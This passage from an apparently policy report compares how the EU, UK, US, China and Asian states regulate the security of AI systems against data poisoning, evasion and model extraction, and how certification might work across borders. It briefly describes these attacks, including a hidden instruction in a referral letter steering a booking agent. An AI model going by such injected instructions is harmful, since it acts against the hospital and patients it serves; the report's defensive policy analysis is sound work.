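| Secure deployment | 10. Communication with users and others affected |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Updates and other fixes; 12. Monitoring |
| Secure end of life | 13. Disposal of data and models |

Each principle contains several provisions, most of them addressed to particular roles. The company that builds the hospital scan reader is the "developer". The hospital that runs it is the "system operator", and also a "data custodian" if it controls the scans used for training.

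### What the standard requires on each attack

As in the Chinese standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A company that claims to meet the standard must satisfy every applicable requirement but can choose not to follow a recommendation.

| Attack | "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Check and clean data; document the origin and use of public training data | Record each source's address and the date of collection; search logs for signs of poisoning |
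| Evasion | Design the system to withstand attacks; test it before release | Use independent testers; test again after a major update |
| Extraction | Put controls on any API offered to outsiders; protect confidential weights | Check whether answers let users reverse-engineer the model or its training data |

The standard's main requirement on poisoning is that "Developers shall document how they obtained the public training data". The reason given is that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". The record is supposed to help them find out whether a reported attack reached their dataset.

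But the details that would make such a search possible are only recommended. A developer could meet the requirement by naming a large public archive and describing how it used the text, without listing any pages. The developer would also need to record when it copied each page, because a malicious Wikipedia edit may stay live for only minutes and the address alone wouldn't show whether the copy included it. China's standard on training data is stricter about addresses, which it requires for samples from websites.

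The evasion provision is the most demanding as written. It requires developers and operators to ensure that systems are designed and built "to withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". Taken literally, this would rule out even the most robust image classifiers. The standard sets no attack budget or pass mark, and another provision states that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" after a company has applied its controls. Assessors will therefore probably have to treat the evasion provision as a duty to make a reasonable effort, and they may disagree about what is reasonable.

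The standard requires developers that offer an API to outsiders to "apply controls that mitigate attacks on the AI system via the API", and gives limits on the rate of queries as an example. Such limits do little against someone copying a model through thousands of accounts, and the provision doesn't mention identity checks or searching for patterns across accounts. The standard protects model weights more directly, by requiring "proportionate protections" wherever the weights could be confidential.

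Some of the less prominent provisions may do more good. Developers and operators must publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and in 2025 most AI companies had no such policy specific to AI. Developers must release cryptographic hashes for the model components they supply. An operator that uses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing and share the justification with users. Because some weaknesses have no patch, developers must also have a contingency plan for when they can't provide an update.

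### Uptake so far

There is little evidence that companies use the standard. ETSI has a companion document, TS 104 216, on how to assess a system against the standard, so buyers who want proof can specify that method. *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, a set of slides from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, appears on the certification website of NASK, a Polish research institute. That suggests some interest from certifiers abroad but doesn't show that anyone has certified a product.

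The slides also describe the centre as the national technical authority on cyber security, not a regulator. It can advise a British company on the code but can't penalise one for ignoring it. For now, customers who write the standard into their contracts are the most likely to enforce it.

### NIST's unfinished guidance

The United States has no general law on AI security. The FDA regulates AI software that reads medical scans, but no comparable regulator oversees how companies that sell hiring tools protect their models against attacks. The closest thing to a common baseline is NIST's guidance, which companies may choose to follow and agencies can build into their own rules and contracts.

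One NIST project adapts SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies use to protect their systems. The catalogue includes controls for access rights, logging and backups, and it predates most of the attacks on AI described here. A control overlay is a ready-made selection from the catalogue with extra instructions for a particular purpose. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* lists planned overlays for five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development.

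The predictive overlay could show a hospital that fine-tunes a scan reader which existing controls to apply to the training images and the weights. The hospital wouldn't need to set up a separate security programme for AI. It could also ignore the overlay, because NIST lets organisations borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as they find useful.

NIST had hoped to issue the first overlay for public comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. It released an annotated outline in January 2026, and that was still the newest document on the project's page in late October 2026.

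An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The change doesn't alter NIST's earlier documents, so anyone looking for its guidance now has to search under both names.

The second project is the Cyber AI Profile, now called the Cyber SI Profile. NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of security goals that many organisations already use, and the profile applies it to AI. The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first concerns protecting models and training data. The draft assumes that an organisation already has a security programme and helps it decide what to do first.

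Comments on NIST's draft *Cyber AI Profile* closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions in April and May. The profile's web page still lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST has yet to publish a full public draft, so a final version is some way off.

NIST is also revising its taxonomy of attacks, and on 9 November it released a draft of a new edition that focuses on attacks on AI agents (NIST, 2026). Comments are open until 18 December. Companies that cite the 2025 edition in their contracts or test plans may soon want to update those documents.

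### Security through defence contracts

The US government can require more from its suppliers than from companies in general. Congress used that power in two sections of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025.

Section 1512 gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must address model extraction, model tampering, data leaks, prompt injection and attacks through suppliers, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The Pentagon also had to review its existing practice and report to Congress by 31 August 2026. The report was still pending in early August, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

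Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and then change its procurement rules so that contractors have to follow it. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) says the framework must cover data poisoning, adversarial tampering, insider threats, and the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems and data. The framework applies to model weights, source code and development data, and to any contractor that develops, deploys, stores or hosts these for the Pentagon.

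The strictest requirements, which apply to the most capable systems, must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's category for computers that handle intelligence and military command. No American state law on AI sets so high a standard for weights. But the section covers only AI that the Pentagon acquires, so a developer's most advanced model could remain outside the framework until then, even if foreign spies already want it.

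Neither section clearly covers evasion by altered images. "Adversarial tampering with artificial intelligence systems" might include painting a vehicle so that a drone's software fails to recognise it, but the phrase more naturally describes someone interfering with the software. The Pentagon could clarify this when it writes the framework.

It also has some freedom to set lighter requirements for contractors. Congress told it to weigh the security benefits of the rules against how much they would slow AI development, and to tailor them to each contractor's tasks, so a company that only stores a model need not meet the same rules as the company that trained it.

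The main weakness is that section 1513 sets no date for adding the framework to the procurement rules. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* explains that contractors will have to comply once that happens. The section's only deadline was for a progress update to Congress, due on 16 June 2026, 180 days after the act became law.

Four weeks after that date, the Pentagon suspended part of the most obvious means of enforcing the framework. Under Section 1513, the framework should, as far as feasible, extend existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. Many contractors would have needed an outside assessment in CMMC's second phase, due to begin on 10 November 2026. On 13 July the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, suspended that phase with immediate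 effect, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). A task force had 60 days to propose something "realistic" and "scalable".

The Department of War kept the first phase, in which contractors assess themselves, and still enforces NIST's rules for protecting sensitive information on contractors' systems. A contractor that lies in a self-assessment risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act. But self-assessment works poorly for AI security, because the paperwork for a backdoor search shows little about how well the search was done.

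The department's officials gave cost as a reason for the suspension, which is a fair concern because small suppliers would have had to pay for outside assessments before they could win any work. A compromise would be to require outside assessment only where a contractor holds the weights or training data of a system whose failure could kill people.

Congress could set a deadline in the next defence act. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

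### Sharing information about attacks

A company that spots an attack can warn others, but sharing data with competitors carries legal risks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks by protecting companies from certain lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of a cyber threat with each other or with the government.

Under the act, breaking into a server to alter training data is plainly a cyber threat. Model extraction is harder to classify, because the act's definition of a threat excludes conduct that *only* violates consumer terms of service. A developer could argue that a copier who uses false identities and evades bans does more than violate those terms. This uncertainty helps explain why developers' lawyers hesitate to share details of suspected copying. An amendment naming model extraction would remove the uncertainty.

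The act is also temporary. It lapsed briefly in autumn 2025, and Congress revived it for short periods. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would extend it through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

Other forms of cooperation are at an early stage. Lawfare reports that the fiscal 2026 defence act directs the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. NIST brought together more than 400 people in May to discuss how to handle AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces the resulting report, lists information sharing and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as future work. A hospital that finds its AI scan reader misses tumours in one group of patients still has no agreed way to warn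 other hospitals that poisoned training data may be the cause.

### The federal move against state laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fill part of the gap by requiring large developers to publish how they secure their model weights. The federal government has been trying to stop states from passing such laws, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and six months later states were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

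Congress can override state law. The June draft bill, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would block state laws on AI development for three years. The duties in SB 53 and RAISE to secure unreleased weights look like rules on development, so the bill could suspend them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

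The dispute continued into late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since December 2025.

Supporters of pre-emption argue that a developer shouldn't have to follow fifty different laws. For weight security, that burden is small so far because the California and New York laws are nearly identical on this point. If Congress overrode them without a national rule ready to replace them, most American developers would have no legal duty to describe how they protect their weights.

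| American measure | Whom it would bind | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST control overlays | Nobody directly | Outline of one overlay; no public draft listed |
| Cyber AI Profile | Nobody directly | Preliminary draft; NIST is reviewing comments |
| Section 1512 | The Pentagon | Law; policy was due in June, report in August |
| Section 1513 | Pentagon contractors | Law; no deadline for the framework |
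| Outside assessment under CMMC | Pentagon contractors | Suspended since 13 July |
| Three-year block on state laws | The states | Draft bill published in June |

### Singapore, South Korea, Japan and India

The four Asian countries range from detailed advice without legal force to legal force without much detail.

| | Singapore | South Korea | Japan | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | Guidelines on Securing AI Systems | AI Basic Act | AI law without penalties, plus guidelines | Information Technology Act of 2000 |
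| Poisoning | Advice on checking data and suppliers | General risk management | General advice on security | An offence in some cases |
| Evasion | Advice on testing and on monitoring inputs | General risk management | General advice on security | No clear rule |
| Extraction | Advice on controlling and logging queries | No specific duty | General advice on security | Possibly an offence |
| Who checks | Nobody, unless a company seeks a certificate | The science ministry | The government can investigate and advise | Police, courts and the national response team |

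Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published its guidelines on securing AI systems in October 2024, three months before the British code. They follow the same five stages as that code, from planning to disposal. A longer companion guide, which the agency says is not mandatory, suggests specific measures for each stage. The agency advises system owners to assess the suppliers of their data and models, test a system before release, and keep records of the queries it receives.

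In October 2025 the agency opened a consultation on an addendum about AI agents, which can act on other systems as well as answer questions. In the addendum, the agency asks owners to map an agent's workflow step by step and place controls where something could go wrong. If the hospital let an agent read referral letters and book scans, the map would show that text from outsiders reaches a program with access to the booking system, so a hidden instruction in a letter could do real damage. The owner could then limit what the agent may book without a person's approval.

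In April 2025 Singapore's cyber security agency extended its Cyber Trust mark, a voluntary certificate for organisations with good security, to cover AI. Independent bodies assess how an organisation manages risk, but certification doesn't establish that a particular model resists a particular attack.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. It requires operators of "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used in medical devices, hiring and energy supply, to have a risk management plan, arrange for human oversight and keep records of the measures they take to make the system safe and reliable. A separate article applies to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a threshold set by the government. Developers of these models must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, monitor safety incidents and report the results to the science ministry.

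Poisoning and evasion can make a system unsafe, so a serious risk management plan would have to cover them. As under the EU's AI Act, a company that makes AI for reading medical scans has less reason to defend against extraction, because copying the model doesn't endanger patients. The company may not need a new plan, because the act accepts equivalent measures taken under other laws, such as medical device laws.

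The science ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order a company to correct it or stop. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), far less than thorough attack testing would cost. The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For a large company, an order to stop is a more serious threat than the fine. The act also directs public bodies to give priority to certified products when they buy high-impact AI, which may influence suppliers more than the fine.

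Japan's AI law, passed in May 2025, mainly promotes the technology. Companies must cooperate with government measures, and the government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give advice, but the law contains no penalties. Separate guidelines for business, first issued in April 2024, list security among ten principles and ask developers to keep up with new methods of attack. Japan's AI Safety Institute has also published a guide to red teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers. It explains how to plan an exercise, whom to involve and how to report the findings. The guide is mainly for systems built on language models, so the maker of a scan reader would have to adapt it.

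The Japanese approach relies on companies caring about their reputation and their relations with ministries. This may work with large domestic firms that deal with the same officials every year. It gives the government little influence over a foreign developer, and a hospital that bought a poisoned model couldn't use the law to get compensation.

India has chosen not to pass an AI law for now. In guidelines from November 2025, the government concluded that existing laws could deal with most of the risks. The Information Technology Act of 2000 is the most relevant to attacks on models. It lets victims claim compensation from anyone who, without permission, copies data from a computer or alters information in a way that reduces its value. Doing so dishonestly or fraudulently is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison.

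The law covers an intruder who alters a hospital's training images. A technician allowed to add scans could claim to have had permission, although the hospital would answer that the permission didn't extend to falsified ones. Someone who copies a model through a customer account could make a similar claim. The law is least suited to evasion attacks, because a clinic that submits a doctored scan to an insurer changes nothing on the insurer's computer. A prosecutor would do better to charge the clinic with ordinary fraud.

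Computer crime law targets attackers and doesn't tell developers how to defend their models. Indian regulators provide some of this guidance. In August 2025, a Reserve Bank of India committee recommended that banks adopt board-level AI policies and test their models against attacks, but these recommendations don't bind banks until the Reserve Bank acts on them. CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team, has added AI bills of materials to its technical guidelines.

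Since 2022, India's CERT-In has also required companies to report cyber incidents, expressly including attacks on AI systems, within six hours of noticing them. The rule will produce early reports of break-ins but few of poisoning, because companies can take months to notice poisoning, and six hours is rarely enough to tell whether a model's strange answers come from an attack or a fault.

### Speed and enforcement

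Voluntary texts are usually published sooner than standards that support a law. The British code became a European Standard in just over ten months. The EU's own cybersecurity standard for high-risk AI, which the Commission requested in May 2023, is due for publication in January 2027, three years and eight months later. This comparison makes the British route look better than it is, because the EU's standard has to match the wording of a statute and companies will use it to show that they obey the law. ETSI could leave "withstand" undefined in the voluntary standard because no one can be fined for misreading it.

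NIST's first overlay has missed its planned date by about a year, even though it would be voluntary.

Revision matters more for AI than for most products because the attacks change quickly. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the reasoning behind Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI security. A fixed list of defences in a statute would soon become outdated. Singapore could respond to the spread of agents with an addendum, while the EU needed a new regulation just to change the dates in its AI Act.

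A voluntary standard such as EN 304 223 works least well on the companies that most need it. It is useful to developers that already take poisoning seriously, but others can ignore it and sell a cheaper product, and their customers can't easily see the difference. Only a binding duty with compliance checks removes that advantage. South Korea has such a duty, but its fines are small and delayed. The Pentagon has one in law, but the framework has no date, and the Pentagon has suspended the outside assessments that would have tested compliance.

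A government can put a short, stable duty in law and leave the technical detail to a document that experts can revise. Section 1513 and the EU's AI Act both take this approach, but the duty has little effect until the detail exists, and neither law has it yet. Public buyers can act before then. A hospital authority in Britain or Singapore could use its next contract to require the maker of a scan reader to meet EN 304 223, including the recommended source addresses and dates as well as the compulsory items, and pay an independent tester to check.

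## Which measures work across jurisdictions

A company that sells the same scan reader in Britain and Singapore would like to do its security work once and use the evidence in both countries. Governments can allow this by adopting the same text, such as an international standard. They can also keep different texts that require the same technical measure, so that one set of records or tests satisfies all of them. Or one country can accept another's certificate, which leaves the company little else to prove.

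### Four conditions

A measure is likely to work the same way in several countries if it meets four conditions:

- Assessors anywhere can check it in the same way.
- It doesn't depend on a state's view of acceptable content.
- A shared standard or test for it exists.
- It doesn't set one state's companies against another's.

How many of these four conditions a measure must meet depends on how closely the countries want to cooperate. A standards body can adopt a foreign text before anyone knows how to check compliance with it. A government that accepts a foreign certificate gives up its own inspection, so it will probably insist on all four.

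Cryptographic hashes meet every condition. Engineers in Beijing and Boston who apply the same hash function to the same file get the same hash, whatever the file contains. China promotes its own hash function, SM3, but a developer can publish two hashes for each file with almost no extra work.

China's content sampling fails the condition on acceptable content. Any country could copy the arithmetic, but the risks that inspectors look for include breaches of "socialist core values". The training-data standard also calls for a database of at least 10,000 keywords for finding risky data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*. A European regulator would need to check for different risks and use different keywords, so the same pass mark would mean something else.

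Sanctions fail across jurisdictions because, by design, they set one state's companies against another's. Allies can copy each other's sanctions lists only if they already agree on who is responsible, and the target's government may retaliate, as China has threatened to do over distillation.

Any developer can limit querying, and Chinese developers have models worth protecting too. But the current disputes are mostly between American and Chinese companies, so the two governments are unlikely to agree on which accounts to block. For securing model weights, encryption works the same way everywhere, but an assessor has to see a developer's defences to check them, and few developers would show those to a foreign inspector.

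### What each jurisdiction asks for

In the table, "absent" means that the jurisdiction has no rule or official advice aimed at the measure. The American column covers only federal law, so it omits the California and New York laws on weight security. "Used in filing" marks Chinese standards that are formally voluntary but that a company has good reason to follow if it must file a generative AI service with the regulator.

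| Measure | EU | UK | US | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source records | Binding for general-purpose models; for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary; used in filing | Voluntary |
| Hashes and signatures | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Binding only as a general duty to secure data | Voluntary |
| Content sampling | Absent | Absent | Absent | Voluntary; used in filing | Absent |
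| Robustness tests | Binding from December 2027 | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Limits on querying | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Absent | Voluntary |
| Weight security | Binding for the most capable models | Voluntary | Voluntary; defence contract rules pending | Binding only as a general duty to secure data | Voluntary |
| Incident reports | Binding | Binding in some sectors | Binding in some sectors | Binding for serious network incidents | Binding in some sectors |
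| Sanctions | Binding, for cyberattacks | Binding, for cyberattacks | Binding, for cyberattacks; distillation bill not law | Binding, against foreign sanctions | Absent |

Hashes would transfer most easily between jurisdictions, but hardly any law requires them. All five jurisdictions require some incident reports, but the triggers, deadlines and recipients differ. If poisoned data made the scan reader miss tumours, its American maker would have to tell the FDA about any resulting deaths or serious injuries. A Chinese rule on network incidents might not apply, because no network failed. The maker could still write one description of the attack and reuse it in every report, and a common form would make that easier.

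### One record for several regimes

Source records have the strongest case for working across jurisdictions among the measures that governments already specify in detail, because China and several Western countries ask for nearly the same information. NSA (2025) lists tracking data provenance among the main recommendations of its joint guidance on AI data. China's standard instructs developers to attach the source, web address, dataset name and similar details to every sample. EN 304 223, the European standard that grew out of the British code, recommends recording the web address and when the data was collected.

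A developer could satisfy all three with one record per item. For a web page, the record would hold the address, the dataset's name, the download time and a hash of the content. For bought data, it would point to the contract, which the Chinese standard also requires.

The Chinese list of fields includes user identification numbers. A developer that put these in every record of European users' data could breach the GDPR, which limits personal data to what is necessary. It could instead store a code in the training record and keep the identities in a separate file with restricted access.

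For fine-tuning data generated by an AI system, the Chinese standard also calls for a record of the model's version and the time of acquisition. A Chinese company that followed the standard and trained on Claude's answers would therefore have to record which version of Claude produced them. That record would be very useful to an American court in a distillation case, if China let the company hand it over.

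Source records don't fully meet the condition of a shared standard, because governments haven't agreed on a format. The closest they have come is the G7's list of minimum elements for AI bills of materials, but China isn't a G7 member. It is also easier for an assessor to check that a record matches a file than to check that the developer recorded everything it used.

### The precedent of connected devices

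Certificates for internet-connected consumer devices, such as cameras and door locks, already work across borders. Britain published a code of practice for these devices in October 2018. ETSI turned it into a technical specification in 2019 and a European Standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. Finland then based the criteria for its security label on that standard, as Digital Watch's *Finland issues cybersecurity label for IoT devices* explains.

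Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) based its four-level label on the same standard, EN 303 645. CSA's *Singapore Signs Mutual Recognition Arrangements with Republic of Korea and Germany* (2024) describes the levels. Level 1 bans shared default passwords and requires software updates and a way to report vulnerabilities. Level 2 adds all of the standard's mandatory requirements. Level 3 requires the maker to design for security from the start and have a laboratory analyse the device's software. Level 4 also requires a laboratory to try to break into the device.

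These levels let Singapore match its label to foreign schemes of different strictness. CSA's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* sets out the arrangements.

| Partner | Began | What the partner certifies or requires | Matching Singapore level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 2021; ended August 2025 | Cybersecurity Label | 3 |
| Germany | 2022 | IT Security Label | 2 |
| South Korea | January 2025 | IoT certificate, Basic level | 3 |
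| United Kingdom | January 2026 | Legal minimum for connected products | 1 |
| Japan | June 2026 | JC-STAR label, STAR-1 | 1 |

Mutual recognition isn't always equal. According to CSA's *Singapore Signs MOU with the United Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition* (2025), Britain treats any device with Singapore's label as meeting British law, but a device that meets British law qualifies only for a simpler application for Level 1 of Singapore's label. Japan may ask the maker of a Singapore-labelled device for extra evidence on nine requirements that Level 1 doesn't fully cover. For most Japanese devices, Singapore asks about only one requirement.

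Several features made these arrangements possible. A laboratory in any country can check whether every camera leaves the factory with the same password, and the requirements don't concern political content. Makers save the cost of repeated tests, and no government gives up an advantage over a rival. The schemes also share detailed specifications. When Germany and Singapore extended recognition to routers, they relied on another ETSI specification and its test specification, as Germany's BSI explains.

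Legal requirements also helped create demand. Singapore requires every Wi-Fi router on sale to meet Level 1, though the label is otherwise voluntary. By October 2025, CSA had awarded more than 800 labels.

Even so, recognition remains piecemeal. CSA's *CLS(IoT) for Manufacturers* warns that a company can't use a Singapore label gained through recognition to get a label in a third country. If 11 countries wanted to recognise each other's labels in pairs, they would need

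11 × 10 / 2 = 55 arrangements

Eleven countries set up a joint forum in October 2025, partly for this reason. The members listed in CSA's *Joint Statement on the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative* (2025) include Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not the United States or China. The UK government predicts in *UK setting global benchmark on cyber standards, boosting growth and protecting consumers* that more and more markets will accept devices that meet common standards. Australia's Department of Home Affairs describes the forum more modestly, as a place to share good practice and "explore harmonised standards".

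Recognition can also end when the law changes. Finland closed its label as binding EU security rules for wireless devices took effect. A voluntary label offers less once every device must meet a legal minimum, which may explain the timing, but Germany is under the same EU rules and kept its arrangement. According to Traficom, the Finnish agency behind the label, the rules took effect on 1 August 2025 and the Cyber Resilience Act will replace them on 11 December 2027, so the label schemes may have to adapt again.

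### Whether AI has the same features

AI security has so far followed the same route, but faster. The British AI code became a European Standard in just over ten months, while the device code took about 20. The next step for devices was an agreed way to test products. The AI equivalent, ETSI's method for assessing a system against EN 304 223, was still in development in January 2026, according to WiredGov, a British public-sector news service.

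The requirements are also harder to test. A laboratory can simply check whether a camera has a shared default password, but it can't determine whether a scan reader "withstands" attacks until someone defines the test in detail, and retraining the scan reader can make the result out of date.

However, some items in EN 304 223 resemble the basic requirements for devices. An assessor can quickly check whether a developer has published a vulnerability policy, released hashes for its model files and documented its public training data. Countries could start with a first-level AI label that covers only these items, plus the address and date of each source. The label would not show whether a model resists evasion attacks, and its design should make that obvious to buyers. A higher level could require attack tests by an approved laboratory, as Singapore's Level 4 does for devices.

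Such a label would work best for products like the scan reader, whose makers in different countries all gain from easier exports. It is less likely to work for the largest language models, because governments treat these as strategic assets, and accepting a rival's certificate would mean trusting its inspectors on national security.

### Joint guidance

Governments have so far agreed on AI security mainly through joint advice from their agencies. In November 2023, the British and American cybersecurity agencies published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* with agencies from 16 other countries, including Germany, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The NSA's May 2025 guidance on AI data has signatories from only the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, and China signed neither document.

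Two documents are too few to show that fewer governments sign more specific guidance, and the G7's list for AI bills of materials is at least as detailed. Signing the guidance doesn't oblige a government to change its own rules, so a company can't present it to a regulator as proof of compliance.

Joint guidance can still be used to write a standard. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) says that EN 304 223 builds on the 2023 guidelines and the British code. Countries that had signed the guidelines therefore already knew much of the standard's approach.

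### ISO/IEC 27090 and 42001

International standards are the main channel that includes China. ISO and IEC, the two main global standards bodies, published their first standard devoted to attacks on AI on 14 October 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (ISS, 2026). Work on it began in 2022, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*. The standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, model stealing and membership inference. It spends about a page on each, describing the attack, its consequences, and ways to detect and limit it.

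ISO/IEC 27090 could give regulators in many countries common names for the attacks. But it offers guidance instead of requirements, and it gives each threat only a page, which leaves little room for test methods. ISO27001security also criticises it for largely disregarding insiders, such as the technician who poisoned the scan reader.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires organisations to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit themselves and correct what goes wrong. Countries have adopted it widely. China did so in November 2024 with minimal editorial changes, according to *GB/T 45081-2024* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Singapore Standards eShop's *SS ISO/IEC 42001:2024* (2024) and ANSI's *INCITS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (2024)* (2024) list identical national versions. Europe adopted it "without any modification" in March 2026, according to iTeh Standards'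 *Information technology*, and standards bodies in more than 30 countries, including Britain's, had until September to adopt it.

Huawei and Alibaba Cloud helped to draft the Chinese version, so rivalry between companies hasn't stopped the standard from spreading. It may have spread partly because it requires so little concerning any particular attack. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) points out that the standard requires a risk assessment but leaves the method to the organisation. A company could earn a certificate after concluding, by its own method, that nobody is likely to attack its scan reader. The certificate covers the company's management and doesn't show that any model resists an attack.

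An international system exists to make such certificates credible abroad. Accreditation bodies check the certifiers, and a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), sets extra requirements for those that audit AI management. The accreditation bodies also recognise each other's work. According to UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, a single worldwide arrangement has replaced two older ones.

Global ACI's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026) offers governments a model clause for accepting certificates from certifiers accredited under the arrangement. The clause applies only "for the relevant standard and scope", so a regulator using it for AI has to check that the foreign accreditation body's recognition extends to ISO/IEC 42001. This check matters because, under the older arrangement for certification, IAF called certificates "equally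 reliable" if the certifiers worked to the same standard, but "equivalent" only if the certified organisations also shared a standard.

Certifiers evidently still see value in local approval. In March 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI, unrelated to the German agency with the same initials) announced that it was the first to hold American, British and Dutch accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 (BSI, 2026). It would have less reason to hold all three if buyers everywhere accepted any one of them.

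### Mappings between frameworks

A mapping matches each requirement in one document to its nearest counterpart in another, so a company can see which evidence it can reuse. ETSI has mapped EN 304 223 to NIST's Cyber AI Profile and Singapore's guidelines. If the scan reader's maker has already documented its training data for a British hospital, the mapping could show the maker which of a Singaporean hospital's questions it can answer with the same file.

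But the nearest counterpart may require less, or may change. NIST's profile is still a preliminary draft, so ETSI may have to redo that mapping. Mappings can also contain errors. Huwyler links poisoning to "Control 6.3.1" of ISO/IEC 42001 and gradual loss of accuracy to "Control 6.4.1", but the standard's table of contents lists no clause with either number. A company that relied on these references in an audit would have trouble finding the controls.

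According to Cadzow's *Polish presidency AI workshop* (2025), ETSI's mapping to the EU's AI Act identifies gaps by comparing the Act's need for standards with ETSI's work plan. The mapping therefore doesn't establish that a company following EN 304 223 meets Article 15.

Following ETSI's standard gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission hasn't cited the standard for the Act. EU law also reserves that presumption for standards that the Commission has requested, and its 2023 request went to CEN and CENELEC (SESEC, 2025). ETSI says that the standard's status as a European Standard brings "alignment with European legislation", but this is not legal recognition. Estonia's catalogue entry for the standard lists "None" under directives or regulations.

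EN 18286 is the standard with legal status under the AI Act for a provider's internal procedures. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse many of its documents, but the certificate doesn't give it a presumption of conformity with the Act.

### When the same words hide different tests

A sceptic could object that all this agreement is mostly verbal. Suppose two countries adopt the sentence "the developer shall check a sample of the training images for tampering". One country's assessors examine 4,000 of the hospital's million scans and have a 63% chance of drawing at least one of the 250 manipulated images. The other country's assessors examine 400, and their chance is

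1 − (1 − 250 / 1,000,000)^400 ≈ 0.095, or about 10%

Assessors in both countries could truthfully certify that the developer complied. If each country accepted the other's certificate, developers would go to the cheaper assessor, and the shared text would lower security in the stricter country.

The objection is strong for robustness tests, where changing the attack budget can turn a pass into a fail. It is much weaker for hashes, because two assessors who get different hash values know at once that they have different files. Source records fall in between, since one country may accept a dataset's name while another requires the address of every page.

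More precise wording would help, but governments would need years to agree on sample sizes and attack budgets for every product. They could more quickly agree on what a test report must contain: who the testers were, what they knew about the model, how many images they altered and by how much, and how often the model failed. Each country could then apply its own pass mark to the same results. Japan already does something similar under the device schemes, asking for evidence on nine requirements instead of repeating the whole assessment.

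A British hospital could then use a Singaporean laboratory's report on the scan reader without accepting the laboratory's verdict. If the laboratory had altered images by at most two grey levels and the hospital wanted four, the hospital would need to pay only for the four-level test.
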